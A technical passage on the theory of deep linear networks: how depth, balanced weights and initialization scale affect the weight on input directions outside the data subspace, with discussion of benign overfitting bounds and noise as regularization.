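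## Deep linear networks on noise-free data: how depth changes the off-subspace weight

In a network of depth L, noise-free training changes the off-subspace weight only through the L - 1 later layers, because the first layer's off-subspace block stays frozen. For balanced weights and one output, extra layers can make the trained network more or less sensitive to inputs outside the data subspace, depending on whether the norm of the on-subspace part of the map must grow or shrink to fit the data.

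### The flow of the end-to-end vector

Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that, from balanced weights, gradient flow moves the end-to-end vector w of a one-output network according to

dw/dt = -‖w‖^(2 - 2/L) [∇J(w) + (L - 1) Π_w ∇J(w)],

where ∇J is the gradient of the ordinary regression loss and Π_w = w w^T/‖w‖^2 projects a vector onto the direction of w. The width of the hidden layers does not appear.

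The first term in the brackets is the gradient from linear regression and comes from the change in the first layer. The second term is the component of that gradient along w. Each of the L - 1 later layers contributes one copy of it, because in a balanced one-output network a change in a later layer can only lengthen, shorten or reverse w. The factor in front of the brackets slows the movement when w is short. For L = 1 the factor is 1 and the second term disappears, which leaves linear regression.

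Real training takes finite steps from weights that are only roughly balanced. Arora and colleagues tested whether the equation still applies by training networks of depth 2 and 3 on a regression problem with 2,565 gas-sensor readings of 128 features each. Their loss curves closely matched those of a one-layer model trained with the discrete version of the formula, and networks with hidden layers of 1 and 100 units converged at similar speeds. This is good evidence for the equation, but the experiment tracked the training loss, which does not depend on the off-subspace weight when the data lie in a subspace.

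Now split w into w_x = Pw, the part on the data subspace, and w_y = P_perp w, the off-subspace weight. The loss depends only on w_x. Writing ∇_x J for its gradient there, He and colleagues obtain

dw_x/dt = -‖w‖^(2 - 2/L) ∇_x J - (L - 1) ‖w‖^(-2/L) (w_x^T ∇_x J) w_x,

dw_y/dt = -(L - 1) ‖w‖^(-2/L) (w_x^T ∇_x J) w_y.

The second equation has no regression term. All the movement of w_y comes from the later layers, which stretch or shrink the whole of w in order to correct w_x. The right-hand side is a multiple of w_y, so w_y keeps its direction, and if it starts at zero it stays there. (The unbalanced two-layer network in the previous section, which began as the zero map and still acquired an off-subspace weight, has no balanced counterpart. A balanced network that computes zero has all its weights at zero.)

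In the two-input example, suppose the inputs are (x, 0), the targets are x, the average x^2 is 1, and w starts at (0.1, 0.1). The regression term points along (0.9, 0), and its projection onto w is (0.45, 0.45). With two layers, w moves along the sum of these vectors, (1.35, 0.45). With five layers, it moves along (0.9, 0) plus four copies of the projection, which is (2.7, 1.8). The off-subspace weight therefore initially rises a third as fast as w_x at depth 2 and two thirds as fast at depth 5.

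### Where the off-subspace weight grows and where it shrinks

w_y grows when w_x^T ∇_x J is negative and shrinks when it is positive. In the example, this product is w_x(w_x - 1), so w_y grows while w_x is between 0 and 1 and shrinks while w_x is above 1 or below 0.

He and colleagues drew phase portraits of the paths for L = 5 and L = 100, with one coordinate on the subspace (w_x) and one off it (w_y). The best-fitting maps form a vertical line, since w_x has a single correct value and w_y can take any value. Paths that start to the right of the line, where w_x is too large, end with a smaller w_y than they started with. They call this a regularisation effect of depth. Paths that start between the vertical axis and the line end with a larger w_y, which is one of the "side effects" in the paper's title. From the same starting point to the right of the line, the 100-layer network ends with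 a smaller w_y than the five-layer network.

Theorem 2.4 of He and colleagues extends this picture to any number of dimensions. They first posted the paper in March 2022 and published it in *Research in the Mathematical Sciences* a year later. Let w_x* be the best-fitting value of w_x. The points where w_x^T ∇_x J = 0 form an ellipsoid that is centred at w_x*/2 and passes through 0 and w_x*. The weight w_y grows while w_x is inside the ellipsoid. The theorem covers starting points w_x(0) in two regions, the inside of the ellipsoid and the far side of its tangent plane at w_x*. It assumes that w_y(0) is not zero and that the path does not meet the ellipsoid up to time T.

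For a start beyond the plane, the theorem gives

‖w_y(T)‖^2 - ‖w_y(0)‖^2 ≤ C_0 (‖w_x(T)‖^2 - ‖w_x(0)‖^2) ≤ 0,

with C_0 = (L - 1) / (1 + L q^2), where q = ‖w_x(0)‖/‖w_y(0)‖.

For a start inside the ellipsoid, it gives

‖w_y(T)‖^2 - ‖w_y(0)‖^2 ≥ C_T (‖w_x(T)‖^2 - ‖w_x(0)‖^2) ≥ 0,

where C_T is the same expression with the values at time T in place of the initial ones. The proof shows that ‖w_x‖ and the ratio ‖w_x‖/‖w_y‖ both fall along the path in the first case and both rise in the second.

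The first inequality gives a bound on the final ‖w_y‖ that one can compute before training. As L increases, this bound falls towards ‖w_y(0)‖ · ‖w_x*‖/‖w_x(0)‖, and He and colleagues offer it as a partial explanation of the difference between their two portraits. The second inequality is less informative because it has the final off-subspace weight on both sides and gives only a lower bound on the growth, so it cannot rule out a very large w_y.

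The assumption about the path is also hard to check in advance. He and colleagues show that, if the inputs vary equally in all directions of the subspace and the sample is large, the assumption holds for starts inside the ellipsoid until w_x is close to its target. They give no such guarantee for starts beyond the plane. The theorem does not cover starts outside the ellipsoid but on the near side of the plane, such as those with negative w_x in the two-input example.

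### An exact relation from the frozen block

A short derivation using only the frozen block and the balance condition replaces the inequalities with an equation. The derivation does not come from He and colleagues' paper.

With one output, W_L is a row vector, so W_L^T W_L has rank one. Balance makes this matrix equal to W_{L-1} W_{L-1}^T, so W_{L-1} also has rank one, and its single non-zero singular value equals the length of W_L. The same argument applies to each layer below. Every layer therefore has rank one and the same size r. (Wendin and Altafini describe the corresponding property for balanced diagonal layers, which share their singular values throughout training.) The directions of adjacent layers line up, so the sizes multiply to give ‖w‖ = r^L, or r = ‖w‖^(1/L). The first layer must then be

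W_1 = a w^T / ‖w‖^(1 - 1/L),

where a is a vector of length 1 with one entry per hidden unit. Multiplying by P_perp gives the frozen block, a w_y^T/‖w‖^(1 - 1/L). Training does not change this matrix, so it cannot change the matrix's size either:

‖w_y‖ / ‖w‖^(1 - 1/L) = k, a constant.

For L = 1, this means that ‖w_y‖ never changes. For larger L, when the norm of the whole map grows by 1 per cent, the off-subspace weight grows by about (1 - 1/L) per cent, which is 0.5 per cent at depth 2 and 0.8 per cent at depth 5.

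Theorem B.10 of Kunin and colleagues, from 2024, implies the same relation between the start and the end of training. In the notation used here, their theorem identifies the end point for balanced networks of depth L as the map that minimises

(L/(L + 1)) ‖w‖^((L + 1)/L) - w(0)^T w / ‖w(0)‖^(1 - 1/L)

among the maps that fit the data. The gradient of this function is w/‖w‖^(1 - 1/L) minus the same expression at the start. At the minimum it must vanish in every off-subspace direction, which again gives the constant ratio.

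The two-layer case has a longer history. Azulay and colleagues found the function for L = 2 in 2021, on the assumption that training ends at a map that fits the data. Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, proved that the flow does converge to a minimum for a broad class of convex losses, provided that the initial loss is lower than the loss of the zero map. When the minimisers are the solutions of a set of linear equations, as in regression, they also give the limit in closed form. The final off-subspace weight is α w_y(0), with

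α^2 = [‖w_y(0)‖^2 + √(‖w_y(0)‖^4 + 4‖w(0)‖^2 ‖w_x*‖^2)] / (2‖w(0)‖^2).

To compare the constant ratio with Theorem 2.4, treat ‖w_y‖^2 as a function of ‖w_x‖^2. Differentiating the relation gives the slope

(L - 1) / (1 + L q^2), now with q = ‖w_x‖/‖w_y‖,

which is exactly the coefficient in He and colleagues' inequalities. The slope decreases as ‖w_x‖ grows, so the curve bends downwards and lies below each of its tangents. Their first inequality is the tangent at the start of training and their second is the tangent at time T. The bounds with C_0 and C_T therefore hold for every balanced start with a non-zero w_y. The conditions on the region and the path matter only for the signs, that is, for the comparisons with zero.

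Because the curve always rises, the off-subspace weight ends larger than it began if ‖w_x*‖ is greater than ‖w_x(0)‖, and smaller if ‖w_x*‖ is less, whatever path training takes. This also covers cases where the theorem's assumption fails. For example, suppose that the subspace has two dimensions, that the inputs are uncorrelated with mean squares 1 and 10, and that w_x* = (1, 1). The start w_x = (0, 1.2) lies beyond the plane, so w_y shrinks at first. But the start has length 1.2 and the target 1.41, so the path must later enter the ellipsoid, where w_y grows. In a two-layer network that starts with ‖w_y‖ = 0.5, ‖w_y‖ ends at 0.54.

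The constant ratio also keeps the path away from the zero map, where the flow would stop. Because ‖w_y‖ cannot exceed ‖w‖, the relation implies that ‖w‖ is always at least k^L, though this bound can be tiny. In the two-input example, a five-layer network that starts at (-2, 1) must pass through w_x = 0, where w_y is 0.04. After that, w_y grows to 0.59, the same final value as from (2, 1), since only the length of the initial w_x matters. With 100 layers, the path would come within 10^(-34) of the zero map, and in practice training would appear to stop there.

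For several outputs, the same argument shows that P_perp (W^T W)^(1/L) P_perp stays constant, where W is the end-to-end matrix. With one output, this reduces to the constant ratio. With more outputs, the norm of W is no longer enough to determine the size of the off-subspace weight, because each singular value of W can change by a different factor.

### Two starts at different depths

Two starting points in the two-input example illustrate both effects. The target is w_x = 1, so the final w_y solves

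w_y = k (1 + w_y^2)^((1 - 1/L)/2).

w_x must grow from the first start, (0.1, 0.1), and shrink from the second, (2, 1). Both starts are possible at every depth because, as *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) points out, any linear map has a balanced factorisation. If each hidden layer has one unit, the later layers all begin with the weight ‖w‖^(1/L), and the frozen block is a single number, k. The table shows the product of the later layers before and after training, the value of k, and the resulting off-subspace weight.

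| Start | L | Frozen weight k | Later layers before training | Later layers after training | Final w_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.10 | none | none | 0.10 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 5 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 100 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | none | none | 1.00 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
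| (2, 1) | 5 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 1.13 | 0.59 |
| (2, 1) | 100 | 0.45 | 2.22 | 1.12 | 0.50 |

From (0.1, 0.1), the later layers of the five-layer network have to raise their product from 0.21 to 1.10 to fit the data, and this multiplies the off-subspace weight by the same factor. From (2, 1), they have to lower the product. Vega and colleagues' closed form gives the same two-layer values, 0.27 and 0.75. Their convergence theorem does not cover the start at (2, 1), because the initial loss there equals the zero map's loss instead of being lower, but the constant ratio means that training cannot stall at zero there either.

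He and colleagues' inequalities are noticeably looser from these starting points. At depth 5, starting from (2, 1), the first inequality gives an upper bound of 0.65 on the final w_y, whose exact value is 0.59. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), the second gives a lower bound of 0.22, while the exact value is 0.53.

As L grows, the exponent 1 - 1/L approaches 1 and the ratio ‖w_y‖/‖w‖ becomes constant. Training then changes only the length of the map in this example, so each path approaches a straight line through the origin. The line through (0.1, 0.1) meets w_x = 1 at w_y = 1, and the line through (2, 1) meets it at w_y = 0.5, which are the limits of the two sequences in the table. In general the limit is ‖w_y(0)‖ · ‖w_x*‖/‖w_x(0)‖, the same value that He and colleagues' upper bound approaches.

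For a given initial map, each added layer reduces the final size of the off-subspace weight w_y if the on-subspace part starts too long, and increases it if that part starts too short. If the on-subspace part starts at the right length, depth does not affect the final size of w_y. Starting too short is more common, because networks usually start with small weights.

The off-subspace weight can also end up much larger in high dimensions than in the two-input example. Suppose there are d = 100 input dimensions, a subspace of dimension s = 10, a target of length 1 and a balanced start of length 0.1 in a random direction. Typically 90 per cent of the squared length of the initial map lies off the subspace, so ‖w_y‖ begins at about 0.09. It stays there in linear regression, but ends at 0.31 with two layers and 0.70 with five. As depth increases, the final value approaches 3, which is three times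 the length of the correct map.

These values depend on the weights being balanced. Without balance, the frozen block is still constant, but the length of w no longer determines the size of each layer. This is why the three unbalanced two-layer networks in the previous section could start from the same map and end so far apart. A balanced two-layer network with their initial map, (0.01, 0.05), ends with an off-subspace weight of 0.22. Comparing networks of different depths by their initial map is therefore meaningful only if one also fixes how the layers share the map's size.

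### Small layers and a small product

A small start is the usual way to obtain the minimum-norm solution, but "small" can refer to the individual layers or to the map they compute. In a deep network these are very different. If the start is small enough that w_y contributes little to the final length, the constant ratio gives

final ‖w_y‖ ≈ (‖w_y(0)‖/‖w(0)‖) · ‖w(0)‖^(1/L) · ‖w_x*‖^(1 - 1/L).

The first factor depends only on the direction of the initial map. The second, ‖w(0)‖^(1/L), is the size of each layer, so the layers themselves have to be small, not just their product.

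Suppose the target is again w_x = 1 and the initial map has length 0.0001, with w_x and w_y equal. The off-subspace weight then starts at 0.00007. Linear regression leaves this weight unchanged, but it grows to 0.007 with two layers, 0.11 with five and 0.29 with ten. Each layer of the ten-layer network starts at size 0.4, even though the initial map is close to zero.

If each layer instead starts at size 0.1, with the same initial direction, the final off-subspace weight is about 0.07 at every depth, even though the initial map has length 0.01 with two layers and 10^(-10) with ten. Halving the final off-subspace weight requires halving every layer's initial size, which divides the length of the initial map by 4 at depth 2 and by 32 at depth 5.

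The frozen block can also be larger than 1. Since ‖w‖ is at least ‖w_y‖, the constant ratio implies that ‖w_y‖ can never fall below k^L. For k = 1.2 and ten layers, this minimum is 6.2, however small the norm of the correct map is.

Very small layers slow down training because the flow is slow near the zero map. Arora and colleagues saw this on the gas-sensor data with a loss based on the fourth power of the error. From a standard start near zero, a network of depth 4 made visible progress only after about 65,000 iterations, and one of depth 8 still seemed stuck after 100,000. Both improved immediately when each layer started as the identity, passing its input on unchanged. This start is balanced in their setting, but its layers have size 1, so it lacks the protection that small layers provide. By the constant ratio, the final off-subspace weight is then small only if the initial map already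 points almost entirely along the data subspace.

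## Fewer samples than dimensions: the test error caused by random initial weights

When there are fewer samples than dimensions (N < d), the off-subspace weight adds to the ordinary test error. Chatterji and Long (2022, revised February 2023) bound that error for deep linear networks trained by gradient flow until they fit every sample exactly, including the noise in the targets. *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2022) had studied two-layer networks with balanced weights. The later paper builds on it and allows more layers and unbalanced weights.

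Suppose each target is W* x plus noise with mean zero, where W* is the best linear map. The excess risk of a trained map W is its squared test error minus that of W*, which equals the average of ‖(W - W*)x‖^2 over new inputs x.

### What every exact fit has in common

Put the samples in the columns of a d × N matrix X and their targets in the columns of Y. If the samples are linearly independent, the projector onto their span is P = X(X^T X)^{-1} X^T. A map that fits every sample satisfies WX = Y, so

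WP = WX(X^T X)^{-1} X^T = Y(X^T X)^{-1} X^T = W_min.

The right-hand side, which is the minimum-norm solution, depends only on the data, so depth, width, initial weights and the choice of optimiser can affect only W P_perp.

Now let Ω be the matrix of noise in the training targets, so that Y = W* X + Ω, and write X^+ for (X^T X)^{-1} X^T. The error at a new input is

(W - W*)x = (W - W*) P_perp x + Ω X^+ x.

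The last term is the error from fitting the noise, and it is the same for every map that fits the data. Chatterji and Long conclude that depth does not improve a network's ability to "hide the noise". They add that this conclusion is specific to the squared loss and that other losses would need their own analysis.

This conclusion needs a qualification because, in a deep network, label noise also affects how far the later layers move, and therefore the off-subspace weight. In the earlier one-unit example with u1 = v = 0.1 and u2 = 0.5, this weight ended at 0.5 for a target of 1. It ends at 0.61 if noise changes the target to 1.5, and at 0.35 if noise changes it to 0.5. Depth thus leaves the earlier effect of noise unchanged and adds this one, which vanishes only if the frozen block is zero.

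### When fitting noise does little harm

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) examines when overfitting is benign, meaning that the minimum-norm solution fits noisy targets exactly and still predicts almost as well as W*. This requires many directions in which the inputs vary only slightly. The solution can then fit the noise with small weights spread over these directions, and these weights have little effect on new predictions because new inputs also vary little in these directions.

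Chatterji and Long's bound uses the same idea. Let λ_1 ≥ ... ≥ λ_d be the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. The first k directions count as strong, and the rest form the tail. The tail variance T is the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th, and the effective rank R is T^2 divided by the sum of their squares. If all the tail eigenvalues are equal, R is their number, d - k. The paper takes k to be the smallest number for which T/λ_{k+1} is at least a fixed multiple of N, so the tail has many more directions than there are samples.

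For a network with m outputs, the bound then says that, with probability at least 1 - cδ, the excess risk is at most a constant times

(T/N)‖W*‖^2 + m log(m/δ)(k/N + N/R) + (T/N)‖W P_perp‖^2.

The first two terms bound the bias and variance of the minimum-norm solution. The bias comes from the part of W* that the samples don't determine. In the variance, k/N is the usual error from estimating k coefficients from N noisy samples, and N/R is the error from fitting the remaining noise in the tail. Only the third term depends on the network.

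The result assumes that the inputs and the noise have light (sub-Gaussian) tails and that N is at least a constant times each of k, log(1/δ) and the ratio of the total variance to λ_1. The last condition rules out the setting of Advani and Saxe, where every direction has the same variance, because the ratio is then d, which is larger than N. Benign overfitting needs both a few directions with high variance that the samples can cover and many directions with low variance.

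The spike model has this form, with k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the other d - k equal to a small number ε. Chatterji and Long use five outputs, k = 5, d = N^2 and ε = 1/N^2 as an example. The tail variance stays close to 1 as N grows, while the number of tail directions grows much faster than N. With a suitably small first layer and a fixed ‖W*‖, the bound on the excess risk falls in proportion to 1/N, even though the network fits all the noise.

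*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) classifies problems by v = V/(σ_y^2 + V), where V is the variance part of the excess risk for one output and σ_y^2 is the variance of the label noise. As N grows, v can tend to 0, to a value between 0 and 1 (tempered overfitting) or to 1 (catastrophic overfitting). In one of the paper's examples, a change to the covariance matrix whose largest singular value is less than 1/N moves the limit of v from 0 to a value between 0 and 1. Chatterji and Long note that if the minimum-norm solution overfits in a tempered way, so does a deep linear network whose extra term is small.

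### The bound for random initial weights

Advani and Saxe predicted in 2017 that large initial weights would harm deep linear networks when data are scarce. They used a simplified model of a one-output network in which a single number describes all the layers after the first. They derived this model for small, nearly decoupled initial weights, and it does not bound the test error of a particular network.

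Chatterji and Long do give such a bound. They draw the first and last layers at random, with scales α and β, and set every layer between them to the identity. Their definition gives the weights variances α^2 and β^2, but their proofs use α^2/h and β^2/h, where h is the width of the hidden layers. The proofs' convention applies from here on. Under it, the singular values in a wide network are close to α for the first layer and β for the last.

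For α ≤ 1, a sufficiently large β and a sufficiently wide network, the extra term is at most a constant times

α^2 (T/N) [mβ^2 + B λ_1 (N/T)^2 (λ_1‖W*‖^2 + m + α^2 β^2 S m log(N/δ)/h)],

where S is the sum of all the eigenvalues and B is a factor that depends on depth. The term mβ^2 accounts for the initial map. The rest accounts for growth during training, and the lone m inside the round brackets is the contribution of the label noise.

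The proof first shows that the training loss falls exponentially, at a rate of at least a constant times β^2 T. Because the last layer is large, small changes in the other layers are enough to fit the data, and no layer moves by more than 1/(2L) from its initial value. The off-subspace weight can then grow by at most an amount proportional to α times the training error accumulated over time. Min and colleagues used accumulated error in the same way for two-layer networks.

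The scale α sets the size of the frozen block. If α = 0, the trained map is exactly the minimum-norm solution. For small α, the bound shrinks in proportion to α^2.

Increasing β does not have the same benefit. The proof needs β to be at least a constant times

√(LN/T) · (√(λ_1‖W*‖) + (λ_1 m)^(1/4)),

and also at least a constant. Beyond this threshold, a larger β makes training faster but also enlarges the initial map, so the bound gets worse.

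The February 2023 version gives B = L^2(α + 1/L)^4 and describes its bound as growing with depth, but for small α this factor falls as layers are added until L reaches 1/α. The derivation assumes that the sizes of any set of layers multiply to at most a constant times (α + 1/L)β. This fails for sets that leave out the first layer, since the last layer alone has size of about β. Tracking each layer's size separately through the same proof gives a corrected factor, B = (1 + αL)^2, which grows with depth. The minimum β also grows as √L. The result is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that deeper networks do worse. Under balanced weights, depth can increase or decrease the off-subspace weight.

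Width appears only in the last term in the round brackets, and the bound probably understates its benefit. Each entry of the random initial map has variance α^2 β^2/h, so the squared norm of the whole map is typically about m(d/h)α^2 β^2. The bound replaces this with a constant times mα^2 β^2, which does not shrink with width. Chatterji and Long say they do not know whether their bound on the extra term can be improved, and they prove no lower bound on that term.

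### The spike model in numbers

This example uses N = 100, d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.01. The tail then has 990 directions with a total variance of T = 9.9, so T/N = 0.099 and R = 990. The network has three layers, three outputs and 10,030 hidden units, with ‖W*‖ = 1 and δ = 0.01. With all unknown constants set to 1, the minimum β is 12.7. The table uses this β and the corrected depth factor, and leaves out the logarithm in the variance term.

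| Term | Value with constants set to 1 |
|---|---|
| Bias of the minimum-norm solution | 0.099 |
| Variance of the minimum-norm solution | 0.60 |
| Extra term, α = 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Extra term, α = 0.01 | 0.009 |

At α = 0.1, the bound allows the test error from the random initial weights to be twice the error from fitting the noise. Reducing α to 0.01 makes the term for the initial weights negligible.

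These values are only a guide to relative size, because the true constants could be much larger. For the minimum-norm solution, a standard approximation for large Gaussian problems gives a check. Choose ρ so that Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + ρ) = N. The quantity v is then close to

(1/N) Σ_i (λ_i/(λ_i + ρ))^2.

Here ρ is 0.099 and v is 0.17. With label noise of variance 1, the variance part of the excess risk is v/(1 - v) = 0.20 per output, or 0.60 for three outputs, which matches the table. The bias is much smaller than the table suggests. If W* points in a random direction, the same approximation gives a bias of about 0.01.

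The factor T/N also overstates the excess risk from a random off-subspace weight. About 9.9 units of input variance lie outside the span of the samples, spread over 900 dimensions. An off-subspace weight with squared norm 1 and a random direction therefore adds about 0.011 to the excess risk, a ninth of the 0.099 in the bound. The added risk approaches or exceeds the bound only if the weight lines up with the parts of the strong directions that lie outside the span.

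### Simulations with linear networks

In their simulations, Chatterji and Long use the same kind of data, with 100 samples, ten eigenvalues of 1 and the rest 0.01. They draw W* at random with norm 1 and three outputs, and add noise of variance 1 to each target. The networks have three layers, with 10(d + 3) units in each hidden layer. They train the networks by full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.0001 until the loss is below 10^(-7), and average each result over 20 runs.

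In one set of runs, the researchers varied the scale of the first layer and kept the last layer at unit scale. In another, they did the reverse. The excess risk rose with either scale. As either scale approached zero, the trained map approached the minimum-norm solution. They also varied the input dimension and again found that small initial weights led to maps close to the minimum-norm solution, with low excess risk.

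"Low" here means lower than with larger initial weights. If d = 1,000, a random W* of norm 1 produces outputs with a mean square of about 0.02, so a map that always returns zero has an excess risk of the same size. The minimum-norm solution's excess risk is about 0.61, roughly 30 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from fitting noise. The simulations are good evidence that small random weights lead to the minimum-norm solution, but they do not show that this solution predicts well on such noisy data.

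The theorem explains the results for a small first layer. It does not cover a small last layer, because its proof requires β to be large. Chatterji and Long could not prove that the trained map generally approaches the minimum-norm solution as β goes to zero.

The following argument, which is not in their paper, may explain why it comes close in wide networks. Suppose that the last layer starts at zero, the middle layers start as the identity, and the columns of the first layer are orthogonal and equally long. Off-subspace inputs then produce hidden values orthogonal to those of every training input. The gradients for later layers are built from the hidden values of training inputs, so the middle layers still pass the other hidden directions on unchanged and the last layer still gives them zero weight. The off-subspace weight therefore stays at zero at any depth. These initial weights extend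 the ones that Varre and colleagues analysed for two layers.

A wide Gaussian first layer nearly meets these conditions because its columns are nearly orthogonal. At finite width it does not meet them exactly, and some off-subspace weight normally remains even when β = 0. The one-unit network that started with v = 0 and ended with an off-subspace weight of 0.39 is an extreme case. A general proof would therefore need to let the width grow and β shrink.

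### The ReLU comparison

Chatterji and Long also trained three-layer ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs zero when its input is negative. Each of the 500 training inputs had ten independent Gaussian entries. They generated the targets using a random two-layer ReLU network with three outputs, then added noise of variance 1. The trained networks had 50 units in each hidden layer and used the same initialization scheme and stopping rule as the linear ones.

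The excess risk again rose with the scale of the first layer, but the scale of the last layer made little difference. This asymmetry did not appear in the linear simulations.

The frozen block cannot explain the effect of the first layer here, because the 500 training inputs span the whole ten-dimensional input space and leave no off-subspace directions. The network can still fit the noise because it has 3,150 weights (without biases) for 1,500 target values. Large first-layer weights can therefore also do harm by some other mechanism.

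One possible explanation involves lazy and rich learning. In lazy learning, the network stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights, while in rich learning, its hidden features change substantially. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) reports that unequal layers can produce lazy learning even when all the weights are small. Kunin and colleagues find that unequal layers tend to produce lazy learning in two-layer linear networks but can produce either kind in nonlinear ones. This could let the first and last layers have different effects, but neither study tested Chatterji and Long's experiment, so the explanation remains a guess.

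In *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, Zhang and Xu (2019) prove that a random non-zero initial output increases the test error of very wide nonlinear networks in the lazy regime. They remove this error by subtracting an identical copy of the network, which makes the initial output zero. In a linear network of finite width, the same method makes the initial map zero, but training can still create an off-subspace weight.

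### Later extensions

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) give the closest extension to deep linear networks in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*. They derive equations for the typical test error throughout training instead of upper bounds, and they initialize the middle layers randomly rather than as the identity. For Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, the equations become exact as the number of samples, the input dimension and the width grow in fixed proportion.

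Their formula splits the test error into the variance due to limited width, the variance due to limited data, and the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many networks, each with its own initial weights and training set. In their calculations for deep networks, long training on a fixed data set can make the test error rise and then fall as the number of samples increases. Training on fresh samples at every step avoids the lasting limit that a fixed data set puts on accuracy, which makes sense because fresh samples eventually cover every direction.

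This theory includes the effect of random weights that Chatterji and Long could only bound, but it does not give the off-subspace weight separately. It also holds the number of training steps fixed as the network grows, and its equations take a lot of computation to solve for long training. It therefore gives no simple formula for the final off-subspace weight.

Other work considers training that selects a different solution. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies exact fits that minimise norms other than the Euclidean one, and proves conditions for benign overfitting for a wide family of these norms. It also shows that when the norm is the sum of absolute coefficients, Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results. Chatterji and Long cite their own earlier work, in which sparse exact fits can have exponentially larger excess risk than dense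 ones. Exact fits to the same data differ only in their off-subspace weight, so this weight can matter far more than the part of the map they share.

For nonlinear networks, *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proves that gradient flow can bring both the training error and the excess risk close to zero from a specially designed initialization that does not depend on the data. The input dimension is fixed while the number of samples grows, so the samples eventually span the whole input space, as in the ReLU simulations. The result therefore concerns how the network behaves between training points, not along directions that the data never cover.

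## Noise off the subspace: how much data is needed to remove the dependence

Real inputs rarely lie exactly in a subspace. Suppose that each training input is x + σε, where x lies in the data subspace and ε is noise in the off-subspace directions. The noise is independent of x, with mean zero and variance 1 in each direction, and the target g(x) still depends only on the clean input. For one output, with w split into w_x and w_y as before, the expected loss is

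(1/2) E(w_x^T x + σ w_y^T ε - g(x))^2 = (1/2) E(w_x^T x - g(x))^2 + (σ^2/2) ‖w_y‖^2.

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero for every x. The expected loss now has a single minimum, where w_y = 0, however weak the noise is. The noise acts as a penalty on the off-subspace weight w_y but not on w_x.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the general form of this penalty. For any network with squared loss, adding small noise of variance σ^2 to every input has the same effect as adding σ^2/2 times the average squared first derivatives of the output to the loss. The Taylor expansion used in the derivation also gives a term with second derivatives, which Bishop showed is negligible at the minimum when the noise is small. For a linear map, the first derivatives are the coefficients and the higher derivatives are zero, so the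 penalty is exact at any noise level. But Bishop's result assumes a very large data set, and with fewer samples the noise has a further effect.

### Chance correlations

In a finite sample, the noise and the target are slightly correlated by chance, and a least-squares fit exploits the correlation. Take the two-input example with inputs (x_i, σε_i) and targets g_i, and let ⟨·⟩ denote an average over the N samples. He and colleagues solve for the best-fitting weight on the second input:

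w_y = (1/σ) · (⟨gε⟩⟨x^2⟩ - ⟨gx⟩⟨xε⟩) / (⟨x^2⟩⟨ε^2⟩ - ⟨xε⟩^2).

The second fraction does not contain σ. The averages ⟨gε⟩ and ⟨xε⟩ would be zero with unlimited data, but with N samples they are typically of order 1/√N. The off-subspace weight is therefore of order 1/(σ√N). Keeping it below a fixed size requires N to grow as 1/σ^2, so halving the noise strength requires four times as many samples.

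Theorem 2.1 of the same paper extends this to any number of dimensions. For sufficiently large N, with high probability,

‖w_y‖ ≤ C/(σ√N),

where C depends on the target and the distributions of x and ε. Neither depth nor the initial weights appear in the bound, because the best-fitting map is unique once the noisy inputs span the whole space.

C depends only on the part of the target that a linear map cannot fit. In Corollary 2.1, the target is μ^T x plus a remainder of size at most δ. The bound on ‖w_y‖ is then proportional to δ, and w_x differs from μ by at most a constant times δ. If the target is exactly linear, (μ, 0) fits every noisy sample perfectly, so there is no remainder for the noise to correlate with by chance. In the original example with target x, two noisy samples are normally enough to force c = 0 at any σ above zero.

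For large N, the weight in each off-subspace direction typically has size τ/(σ√N), where τ is the standard deviation of what the best linear map leaves unexplained. Label noise also increases τ. He et al. give an example with target x + 0.1 sin(πx), σ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, where w_x is about 1 and w_y is about 0.0066. If x is uniform between -1 and 1, as in their other examples, τ is 0.044 and the typical size of w_y is 0.0044, so a value of 0.0066 is not unusual.

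They also trained networks of depth 2, 4 and 6 on data with three directions on the subspace and two off it, using minibatches and noise levels from 1 down to 1/32. At each depth, ‖w_y‖ averaged over five runs followed the 1/(σ√N) law. Training stopped after 500 passes through the data, and w_y converges slowly when σ is small, so the values at the weakest noise levels may not be final. ReLU networks need more data than the 1/(σ√N) law suggests.

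### Very weak noise and fresh noise

With N fixed, the best-fitting w_y grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so very weak noise with few samples can be worse than no noise. For τ = 0.044 and N = 100, noise with σ = 0.001 gives a typical w_y of 4.4. Linear regression on clean inputs would have kept the initial weight, which might have been 0.1.

This happens because fitting the chance correlation lowers the training loss by about τ^2/(2N) per off-subspace direction at every noise level σ. Weaker noise only means that a larger weight w_y is needed to get the same reduction. Ordinary test error doesn't reveal the large weight, because its effect on new inputs with the same noise depends on the product σw_y, whose typical size is τ/√N for any σ. Predictions get worse when an input moves off the subspace by much more than σ. In practice, training may stop before w_y gets this large, since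 the time it needs grows as 1/σ^2.

This assumes that each sample keeps the same noise throughout training. Bishop instead describes adding a different random vector each time the network receives an input. The chance correlation then changes from step to step and largely averages out. On average, a gradient step in linear regression multiplies w_y by 1 - ησ^2, exactly as the penalty would. For small steps, the remaining fluctuations are typically about τ√(η/(2N)), regardless of σ. With η = 0.1 and N = 100, this is about 0.001 instead of 4.4, but at σ = 0.001 the initial weight takes tens of millions of steps to decay.

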